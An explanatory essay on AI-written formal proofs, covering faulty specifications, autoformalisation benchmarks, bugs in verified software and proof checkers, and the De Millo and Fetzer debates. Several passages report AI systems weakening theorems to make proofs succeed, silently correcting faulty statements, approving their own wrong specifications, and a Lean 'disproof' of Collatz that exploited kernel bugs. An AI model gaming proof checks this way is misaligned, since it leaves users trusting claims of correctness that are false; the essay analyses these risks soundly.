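The xv6 proof took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. The two theorems differ too much for an exact ratio of effort. The MIT researchers also did considerable work, writing instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as their paper. The AlphaProof Code work took four weeks, according to Schock.

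AI systems also reduce the work needed to change a proof. Repairing seL4's proof after one new feature took a person-year. Kaashoek and Zeldovich mention in a footnote that they have since moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean. But generating these proofs still takes so much computation that Lim and colleagues list it among the main things to reduce.

### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He wrote that an expert still had to guide the process, but that he could imagine full automation within a few years. Proofs would then take little effort, and the hard part would be writing the right specification. He suspected that the last obstacle would be cultural, because programmers would be slow to notice that the methods had become practical.

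His prediction about cost came true sooner than he suggested. By July 2026 Aria was proving difficult lemmas without an expert, and by October Claude had written proofs for more than a hundred libraries. He was also right about the specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, wrote in *The proof is in the spec* (September 2026) that the bottleneck had moved to specifications and models. Lim and colleagues reached the same conclusion in November.

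Verification is not yet mainstream. The large proofs of 2026 came from AI companies, security firms and universities. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case closer to everyday use. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic asked a model to formalise one of the company's software packages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't prove that the package is correct.

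Kleppmann also looked forward to programmers writing only a specification and leaving the code and the proof to AI. Most of the large projects instead started from existing code, though the Python interpreter comes closer to what he had in mind.

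## What a checked proof depends on: specification, model and checker

The proofs of seL4, xv6 and libsignal all rest on assumptions, which together make up the trusted base. Most concern the specification, the formal model of the machine and its surroundings, or the software that checks the proof. A valid proof can be useless if the specification or the model contains an error, and a faulty checker can accept an invalid proof.

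### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

As noted earlier, a program can satisfy the postcondition for division, x = r + y × q and 0 ≤ r < y, by overwriting its inputs instead of dividing them:

```
x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0
```

Applying the assignment axiom backwards through the four commands confirms this, because it turns the postcondition into 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 ≤ 0 < 1, which is true whatever the initial state. The program also terminates, so it is totally correct for this specification. Yet if it starts with x = 17 and y = 5, it returns quotient 0 and remainder 0.

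To repair the specification, we fix the inputs with two logical variables, a and b:

- precondition: x = a, y = b, a ≥ 0 and b > 0
- postcondition: a = r + b × q and 0 ≤ r < b

Working backwards now gives a = 0 + b × 0, which means a = 0. The precondition doesn't imply this, and a solver can return a = 17 and b = 5 as a counterexample. Dafny avoids the problem by not letting a method assign to its own inputs.

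A specification is vacuous if every program satisfies it, usually because no state satisfies its precondition. It is too weak if some wrong program satisfies it, and too strong if some correct program does not. Each of these can result from a small slip in the division specification:

| Fault | Slip | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | the precondition requires 0 < y < 1 | no whole number qualifies, so any program passes |
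| Too weak | the postcondition omits r < y | "r := x; q := 0" passes |
| Too strong | the postcondition requires 0 < r < y | the correct program fails on 15 and 5, where the remainder is 0 |

People usually discover that a specification is too strong when the proof fails. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody can prove it.

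Weak and vacuous specifications make the proof easier, so a successful proof doesn't reveal them. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem.

### How often AI systems write the wrong statement

Translating an informal statement into a formal language is called autoformalisation. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems preserve errors when they translate. The test used 12,784 steps from mathematical arguments that experts had judged correct, and a language model added an error to a copy of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a faulty step is provable, the system has changed the step's meaning, which the paper calls silent correction.

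One faulty step claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. When Kimina, a language model trained for autoformalisation, translated the faulty step, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the resulting theorem is vacuously true and easy to prove. When Kimina translated the original step, with 45, it correctly declared x to be a real number.

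All four specialised systems in the test had high rates of silent correction. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps and also the most likely to correct faulty ones. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training such systems to produce correct Lean proofs. The other four systems, general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7, had much lower rates. The benchmark can show that a system is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because it checks only whether each translation is true or false. A system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every faulty one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

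*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how many translations that Lean accepts as well formed also have the intended meaning. The researchers used 227 statements from university textbooks, and counted a translation as faithful if it compiled in Lean and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. The researchers' agent, which combined GPT-5.2 with Lean and search tools, produced translations that compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but faithful translations for only 57.7 per cent. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the grading, and confirmed 54 as wrong.

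One of the 54 came from a theorem about groups of matrices: a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the Lean version but lacks the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

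Access to Lean's error messages raised the translations' compile rate by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that failed the grading. An agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can change what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the statements, and GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted translations for 83.3 per cent of the statements from each model. Two AI systems, one of them Opus 5.5, reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found only four real errors. Zhang and colleagues explain why a smaller share of a judge's rejections are real errors as translations improve. If a judge rejects 10 per cent of good translations and accepts 10 per cent of bad ones, 79 per cent of its rejections are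 real errors when 30 per cent of the translations are bad, but only 8 per cent are when 1 per cent are bad. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the newer models, so the models' overall error rate is unknown.

Both of these studies concern mathematics, but *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications of programs. The researchers gave six AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and asked them to write a precondition and a postcondition for each in the language of the Rust verifier Verus. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. The researchers turned the specifications into executable code and ran them on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Many of these tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's programs.

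Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the tests with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the number 20 first occurs at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that only requires the position to hold a 20 would also accept position 3, so it is too weak. A specification that requires every number in the list to be larger than the one before is too strong, because it rejects this valid list.

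Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all the tests on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent. Three open models did so on between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. If the tests had used only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent, so many of its specifications were too weak.

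Some agents could write a program but not its specification. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. When the same model judged 191 of its own specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49 of them.

### Checking a specification

The most direct remedy is for a person to read the specification. This works well for the four lines above, but a short theorem can depend on long definitions. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom produced with AI. To understand the theorem, a reader must understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has been proved, since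 an error in them could easily have made the theorem false.

Readers should also check that the formal theorem is the one they care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena, 290 theorems have Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code might assume so.

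Experts make mistakes too. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a benchmark for AI provers. The audit found 104 false statements and another 100 that differed in meaning from the original.

A second remedy is to prove small theorems, sometimes called sanity lemmas, about the specification itself. For division, x = 17 and y = 5 satisfy the precondition, so it isn't vacuous. We can also prove that the postcondition allows only one answer for given inputs. Suppose r, q and r′, q′ both satisfy it. Then r − r′ = y × (q′ − q), so r − r′ is a multiple of y. Both remainders lie between 0 and y − 1, so their difference is smaller than y in size and must be 0. The remainders are equal, and so are the quotients. Without r < y, this lemma would be false, since 17 = 17 + 5 × 0 and 17 = 2 + 5 × 3 would both be allowed.

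Some specifications are meant to allow several answers, so a uniqueness lemma doesn't apply to them. One can still test them against wrong programs. If a verifier accepts a division program that stops one subtraction too early, the specification is too weak. The hacks in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark serve this purpose, and Google DeepMind's team did something similar when it put old bugs back into Signal's library.

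*VerusEval* (2026) also checks specifications for both kinds of error, because a verifier's approval of a program does not show that its specification is right. One AI-written specification in that study required a list to have the minimum length but did not require it to belong to the set of permitted lists. A finite number of checks cannot rule out every such error or show that the person who asked for the program described the right task.

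### Models that describe a different system

Even with the right specification, a proof applies to the real program only if the formal model matches that program. An AI system that reads a program and writes the model may produce one that describes something else.

*SysMoBench* (2025) tests this with TLA⁺, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, the benchmark's developers recall asking Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data on several servers. Claude gave them essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It was well formed and passed through a model checker, but it had little to do with how Etcd works.

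The benchmark covers 11 systems. It records the states before and after individual steps in real runs and checks whether the model allows each step. It also checks whether the model satisfies the system's main safety and liveness properties. The latest language models produced almost perfect syntax but averaged only about 46 per cent on agreement with the real runs and 41 per cent on the properties.

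ZooKeeper is a service that coordinates groups of servers. When a server changes its vote in an election, ZooKeeper replaces the old vote with the new one. Claude Sonnet's model of the election kept both votes in a set, so it could count votes that no longer existed. A property proved of this model could therefore be false of ZooKeeper.

The low scores come from language models working without an agent's tools. SIGOPS reports that Specula, an agent the same team built for this task, gets full scores on both measures. But real runs test only the steps that occur in them. In one case, the recorded runs never used a particular kind of lock request, so the benchmark could not evaluate that part of the model.

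Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translator based on a precise definition of the programming language. Correcting a mistake in one of its rules fixes the translation of every program that uses the rule, whereas correcting an AI translation fixes only that translation. They also suggest running the model and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) did this on a large scale. Claude Opus 5.5 copied functions of CPython into Lean line by line, including details such as how C's unsigned numbers wrap round. Each copy had to agree with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tried to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed this review, about 16 per cent of CPython.

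### Where people found bugs in verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their generator, Csmith, writes programs that have only one correct result, so if two compilers produce code that gives different results, at least one is wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code for some valid programs.

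CompCert had bugs, although its developers had proved that its compiled code behaves like the source. Some were in the unproved front end, which prepared the source program for the verified passes. Leroy later extended the proof to cover more of the front end, including C's implicit conversions between integer types.

Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. To reserve a large block of memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The processor's instruction format has only 16 bits for this number, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, but the model had no such limit. The proof therefore covered an instruction that doesn't exist on the real processor. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

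Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimising passes of every other compiler they tested, but no such bugs in CompCert's. This is good evidence for the value of the proof, because the errors they did find in CompCert were outside what the proof or its model covered.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which use several servers to store data or process requests. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs:

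| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, disk and clients | 11 | a crash while saving a snapshot could lose data |
| Specification | 3 | it did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once |
| Tools that run the verifier | 2 | a crash of the prover could count as a successful proof |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right. Most of the errors it found were at the boundary between verified and unverified code. For example, a proof might assume that a message arrives at most once, while a real network sometimes delivers it twice. Ordinary tests are well suited to finding such errors, and testers can concentrate on the boundary because the proof covers the rest.

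### Hardware faults and side channels

Most models assume that memory keeps its contents. In 2014 Kim and colleagues showed that a program can flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, an effect now called Rowhammer. They found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. On such a chip, a program could change data it has no permission to change, even if the kernel's integrity proof is correct.

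Processors can also calculate wrongly. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty processor cores in every several thousand machines. Some of these cores gave wrong results only for certain instructions or at certain temperatures. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no proof about a program can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Engineers can reduce the risk by using error-correcting memory or running important calculations on two machines.

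A side channel can leak secrets even when the hardware calculates correctly. Consider the command

```
if i < n then v := b[a[i]]
```

The test prevents the program from reading beyond the end of array a. But many processors guess the outcome of a test and continue before the outcome is known. If i is too large, the processor may read a secret from beyond the array and use it to choose which cell of b to read next. When the processor finds that its guess was wrong, it discards v, but the cell of b remains in its cache, a small and fast memory. Another program can measure which cells are faster to read and so infer the secret. This is the Spectre attack, published in 2018. A model that has no cache and runs one command at a time cannot represent this attack.

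Researchers can add some of these effects to the model. For example, they can treat the addresses that a program reads as part of its output, then prove that this output doesn't depend on any secret. Such a proof covers only the channels in the new model, and a more detailed model makes the proof harder. A related problem arises in proofs about neural networks, because a computer's arithmetic only approximates the real numbers.

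### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug in how it handled some data types.

Lean users define a data type by listing the ways to construct its values. A tree, for instance, can consist of a number and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the tree type appears inside another type, the list. Lean's kernel handles nested definitions by generating an auxiliary type. If a type had a parameter that none of its constructors used, the kernel dropped that parameter from the auxiliary type and never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of "False". Since every statement follows from a contradiction, a user could then prove anything, including that the Collatz conjecture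 is false.

The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust. nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of a structure's type when an expression extracted a field from that structure. The disproof used such an expression, and nanoda wrongly accepted it. The bug had already been fixed, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. According to de Moura, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

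Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" on 28 July, and Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later. An ordinary user was unlikely to encounter the bug by accident, because Lean's front end, which processes what people type, catches the invalid expression. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had copied the official method for such types. The planned correctness proof for its kernel code did not yet cover these types. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had already warned that an earlier soundness proof did not cover Lean 4's kernel, because Lean 4 had added nested types and another new feature.

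Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the bug on a design that puts too much into the kernel. He prefers an older design by Robin Milner, in which the programming language ensures that only the basic rules of logic can create a theorem. This design does not need to store whole proofs for other programs to check. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

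Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system for cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. Nobody had relied on a false theorem that used these mistakes, but the cases show that a second checker can help. Paulson's point about size still holds, since a smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs. He also acknowledges that Isabelle, which follows Milner's design, has had soundness bugs too.

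Some Lean proofs depend on more than the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely large starting position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. Lean has an optional command, native_decide, that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. Ilunga combined the two results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that proved Fermat's theorem. Using native_decide adds the compiler to the trusted base, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the extra axiom.

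### Several kernels, some with proofs

In October 2026, de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced that Lean would come with four additional kernels. One command now checks a proof with all of them and with the official kernel:

| Kernel | How it differs from the official kernel |
|---|---|
| nanoda | independently written in Rust |
| lean4lean | written in Lean, close to the official design, with a correctness proof still under way |
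| con-leche | written in Lean, with a completed proof of consistency |
| con-ron | a Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that it refines con-leche's checking method |

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory in which it is true. "False" has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out mistakes like the one in July in con-leche's code. Con-leche is also fast enough to check all of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

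The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. But a mistake in con-leche's own code could make it accept a false theorem only if the official kernel had also missed that mistake. Two separate errors are less likely than one, though the Collatz case shows that someone can look for such a pair on purpose.

A faulty compiler could still turn con-leche into a program that behaves differently from the one in the proof. This risk is the reason for con-ron, which is compiled with the Rust compiler instead of Lean's. The two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

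Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People had begun to worry that an AI agent that couldn't find a real proof might exploit a bug in a checker, though Breitner had not seen any agent do this without being asked to. Running several kernels takes time and memory, and de Moura says the present method doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects, which have tens of millions of lines.

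### Why the consistency of set theory remains an assumption

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms. Further work cannot remove every assumption of this kind because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and checkable set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

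Lean's logic is closely tied to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus an axiom that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) cite earlier work showing that if either system is consistent, so is the other. They also prove that the two systems have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

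If Lean's logic is consistent, Lean cannot prove, without any assumption, that a kernel which accepts every valid Lean proof never accepts a proof of "False". Such a proof would establish the consistency of Lean's logic within Lean itself, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless the logic is inconsistent. A stronger theory can prove that Lean's logic is consistent, but then one has to assume that the stronger theory is consistent. Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

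The main reason to believe that ZFC is consistent is that mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. The evidence for the larger cardinals is similar, but mathematicians have used them less. Most proofs about programs need far weaker axioms. The proof of the division program uses only elementary arithmetic, so it would still hold even if someone found a contradiction in set theory.

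## The dispute over whether programs can be verified

Two papers in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, argued that program verification could not work, and each started a public quarrel. In 1979 three computer scientists argued that nobody would have good reason to believe the proofs. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that even a perfect proof cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do.

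### The argument from trust

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued in three steps:

1. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read its proof, retell it and use the result.
2. Proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to treat them this way.
3. Such proofs therefore cannot give anyone confidence in a program.

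De Millo and colleagues supported the claim about mathematicians with cases in which a published proof was not enough. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group had proved contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but nobody could find a mistake in either. A third group's proof then supported the American result. De Millo and colleagues concluded that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct such errors. They argued that people come to trust a theorem as they restate it in their own terms, find new proofs and apply it elsewhere.

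De Millo, Lipton and Perlis called verifications "long and involved but shallow" and said that nobody would run into a friend's office with one. As an example, they printed a single verification condition for a program that computes Fourier transforms. It filled more than a dozen lines with subscripts and set notation.

De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone could build an automatic verifier, but they imagined a programmer giving one 300 lines of code and returning some hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They feared that people who believed the message would leave out safeguards. The designers of the programming language Euclid had already made no special provision for run-time errors, because they expected people to verify every program. De Millo and colleagues thought that in practice the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED", because every large program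 is imperfect.

They also denied that success with small programs would lead to success with large ones. A sorting algorithm has a short specification that stays the same for decades, whereas the French railways' payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, and real specifications could change daily. They saw no reason to think that a large verification could be the sum of many small ones, or that a modified program would be easier to verify than the original. They argued that programmers should aim for reliability, as engineers do, and give up on perfection.

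### The replies of 1979

The magazine printed eleven letters that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Most were favourable. Richard Hill, who had written statistical software for ten years, could not recall a case where a correctness proof would have been useful. In his experience, the expensive errors were in specifications that didn't match what users needed.

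Leslie Lamport, one of the two writers who defended verification, rejected De Millo and colleagues' account of mathematics. He wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a "general election" cannot decide which. This is true, but De Millo and colleagues had asked how people come to believe a theorem, not whether it follows from the axioms.

W. D. Maurer accepted that nobody would read the proofs but denied that this mattered, since people trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce. He calculated that a computer executing a million instructions a second could check all 1,907 pages of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* in under two hours. For large programs, he pointed out that a main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 separate proofs, and that a careful change to one subroutine leaves most of the other proofs unaffected.

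Maurer also had a story about a proof that someone did want to hear. A colleague could not find a variant for a short sorting program. The program compares entry I of a list of 100 numbers with the next entry. If they are in order, it raises I by 1. If not, it swaps them and lowers I by 1, or raises it if I is already 1. It stops when I reaches 100. Because I moves up and down, 100 − I is no use as a variant. Maurer found the answer a mile down the motorway and drove back to tell his colleague. Let U be the number of pairs, adjacent or not, that are in the wrong order. Then 2U − I + 99 is a variant:

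| Case | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap, I greater than 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap, I equal to 1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |

De Millo and colleagues answered that Maurer had enjoyed this problem because the program was compact and clean. They asked whether he would think as hard about a report writer deep inside an accounting package. The question is fair, since most code is more like the report writer, but it doesn't answer his comparison with compilers.

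Ten years later John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp, gave a fuller version of Maurer's reply in a draft memo, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989). McCarthy wrote that researchers had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be "too long and dull to be verified by hand" and had meant computers to check them. When one of the 1979 letters had asked who would verify the verifier, McCarthy answered that the verifier is a single program, so wide use can justify a great deal of human work on checking it. The small kernels of modern proof assistants rest on the same reasoning.

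In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport said that the 1979 paper made some excellent observations but gave readers a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic view of verification that only naive people held. He added that there were unfortunately quite a few such people.

### Proofs that nobody reads

The prediction that the message would never be "VERIFIED" was wrong, because AI systems now write proofs of millions of lines that proof assistants accept. The claims about scale have held up only in part. Separation logic lets people build large proofs from small ones, but the seL4 team found that changing a verified program took little work in some cases and a great deal in others.

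The argument from trust fails for the proof itself, because a kernel can check every step mechanically. It still applies to everything the kernel does not check. Only people can judge whether a specification describes what they want, and they find mistakes in it much as mathematicians find mistakes in proofs, by reading it, using it and looking for counterexamples. Thousands of lines of definitions that nobody has read deserve about as little trust as De Millo and colleagues gave to unread proofs.

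They also objected that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. This objection may matter more now, because an AI system that writes both can put the same misunderstanding into each, and the proof will still succeed.

They also expected readers to learn something from a proof, and quoted the mathematician Yuri Manin's view that a good proof makes us wiser. A million-line proof doesn't do this unless someone extracts its ideas. That may be a serious loss for a mathematician, but someone who only wants a decoder that doesn't crash doesn't need the insight.

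### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In his view, a genuine proof is a formal derivation, and the social process only helps mathematicians decide which published proof sketches correspond to one. His own objection would apply even if every program had a flawless formal proof.

Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are "causal models of those structures". Three of his critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, summarised the argument as follows:

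1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee a program's performance by mathematical means.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for an algorithm, which no machine can execute, but not for a program, which a machine can execute.
3. Fruitless efforts to guarantee the reliability of programs therefore have little to offer and can do much harm.

The logician Jon Barwise reported this exchange to mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He wrote that Fetzer found the summary perfectly reasonable, as long as the statement of purpose described his opponents' position and not his own.

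We can prove by logic alone that the division algorithm gives quotient 3 and remainder 2 for 17 and 5. But a particular chip's output on a given run depends on its circuits, temperature and power supply, which people can learn about only from experience. Fetzer called proofs about abstract objects "absolute verification" and the fallible evidence available for physical systems "relative verification".

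### The quarrel over what verification claims

Ten verification researchers, among them David Gries and Nancy Leveson, answered Fetzer's article in March 1989 with a letter that the magazine printed under the title *Editorial Process Verification*. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for publishing it. They mainly objected that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since he cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and compared their attitude to that of religious zealots. The editor in chief, Peter Denning, replied that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

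Fetzer's evidence for the claim came from Hoare and Dijkstra. Hoare wrote in his 1969 paper that deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal "all the consequences of executing it". But the mathematician Richard Dudley noticed that both Fetzer and Barwise had dropped the phrase "in any given environment" from that sentence. Barwise, who had copied the quotation from Fetzer, apologised, but did not think the phrase settled the matter, because an environment can be either a physical machine or a mathematical description of one. Dudley also found that a later passage in which Hoare called computers "mathematical machines" continues with "HOWEVER" in capitals, after which Hoare admitted that "all the actual evidence" was against these principles.

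The straw man had some basis, since McCarthy, who rejected Fetzer's conclusion, described the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test programs on cases. But the same memo lists what can still go wrong after a proof, including a failing machine and a mistaken specification. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the magazine asked to put the dispute into perspective, thought that verification researchers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had confused the reasons a program works with the weaker reasons people have for believing that it does.

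### Theorems about models

Most critics conceded that a proof cannot guarantee physical behaviour, but denied that this limit is unique to verification. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model, and the result applies to the bridge only as far as the model fits. Bevier, Smith and Young noted that a physical AND gate does not always behave like the corresponding logical function. They argued that if this were enough to break the connection between the gate and the function, physical science would be impossible.

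Barwise thought both sides tended to confuse a model with the thing it models. He also thought models of computers were better than most, because people design computers and understand how they work. He was more worried about modelling a computer's surroundings. A model of an air traffic control system may have to include what its users believe, want and can physically do, and he considered modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison.

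McCarthy separated the two problems with the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification requires the program to clear an aeroplane to land only after receiving a report that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question about inputs and outputs. Another specification requires the aeroplanes to land safely. Proving this requires a theory of sensors, radios and pilots who obey instructions, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that theory.

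The safety engineer Peter Ladkin gives a much shorter reply in *Fetzer* (2019). He considers a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". Every program satisfies it, including one that runs on real hardware, so verification cannot be impossible in every case. This refutes the slogan but does not affect Fetzer's point, because such a specification guarantees nothing about performance.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers the argument valid only against someone who would abandon testing altogether, which the seL4 team has not done. Gerwin Klein told him that the team still tests the code that the proof assumes to be correct, the configurations without proofs, the kernel's speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. Paulson prefers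 Avra Cohn's 1989 critique of misleading claims that exaggerated what people had verified. Both sides had cited her work during the quarrel.

### What Fetzer granted

In February 1990 Fetzer tried to sort out the positions in an online post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990). His verdicts on the main ones were:

| Statement about formal proofs of correctness | Fetzer's verdict |
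|---|---|
| They can guarantee a program's performance conclusively | false |
| They give only relative, inconclusive evidence about it | true |
| They should be the only method of assessing reliability | false |
| They should be the principal method | false |
| They should be one method among several | true |

Charlie Martin, a defender of verification who had long been arguing with Fetzer, replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". So the two had mostly been arguing about the meaning of "verification". Fetzer used the word for a guarantee about a running machine, while Martin used it for a proof that a program agrees with its specification. Martin was even the more cautious of the two. Fetzer would have accepted a proof without tests for a Nintendo game, but Martin pointed out that a proof cannot show whether the game is pleasant to play.

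Some of the disagreement was real. In a letter answering a 2002 column in Communications of the ACM, Fetzer accepted that formal methods can help make programs correct, but argued that only empirical methods such as testing are the right kind for predicting what a physical system will do. He wrote that verifying the blueprints cannot guarantee that the builders have built the house properly. He presumed the debate was over, since he would be astonished if anyone still disagreed. McCarthy, by contrast, thought that computer-checked proofs could greatly increase confidence in real systems, and that many contracts would one day require them.

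McCarthy has the stronger argument here. The compiled division program uses only a handful of processor instructions, and every other program run on the chip helps to test them. Those tests support the model of the processor, and the proof extends that support to pairs of numbers that nobody will ever try. Testing the program on 17 and 5 does not do this, because software can fail on one input and work on all the nearby ones. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Fetzer is right that the evidence about the chip has to come from observation, but predicting the result for an untested input also requires the proof.

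### Verified properties instead of verified software

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" as soon as possible and to say instead which properties of which program they have verified. For example, rather than calling libsignal verified, they would say that a test program using libsignal has forward secrecy in a particular model of an Arm processor.

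Keles is optimistic about formal verification, and his argument for the change is partly social. When researchers called CompCert or seL4 verified, others assumed that the theorem was not trivial, because a proof took years and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Reviewers then examined the work, and other people built on it. He estimates that AI has perhaps multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and reviewers cannot keep up. This is close to De Millo and colleagues' fear that proofs would go unread, although the concern is now unread definitions, since the proofs no longer need readers.

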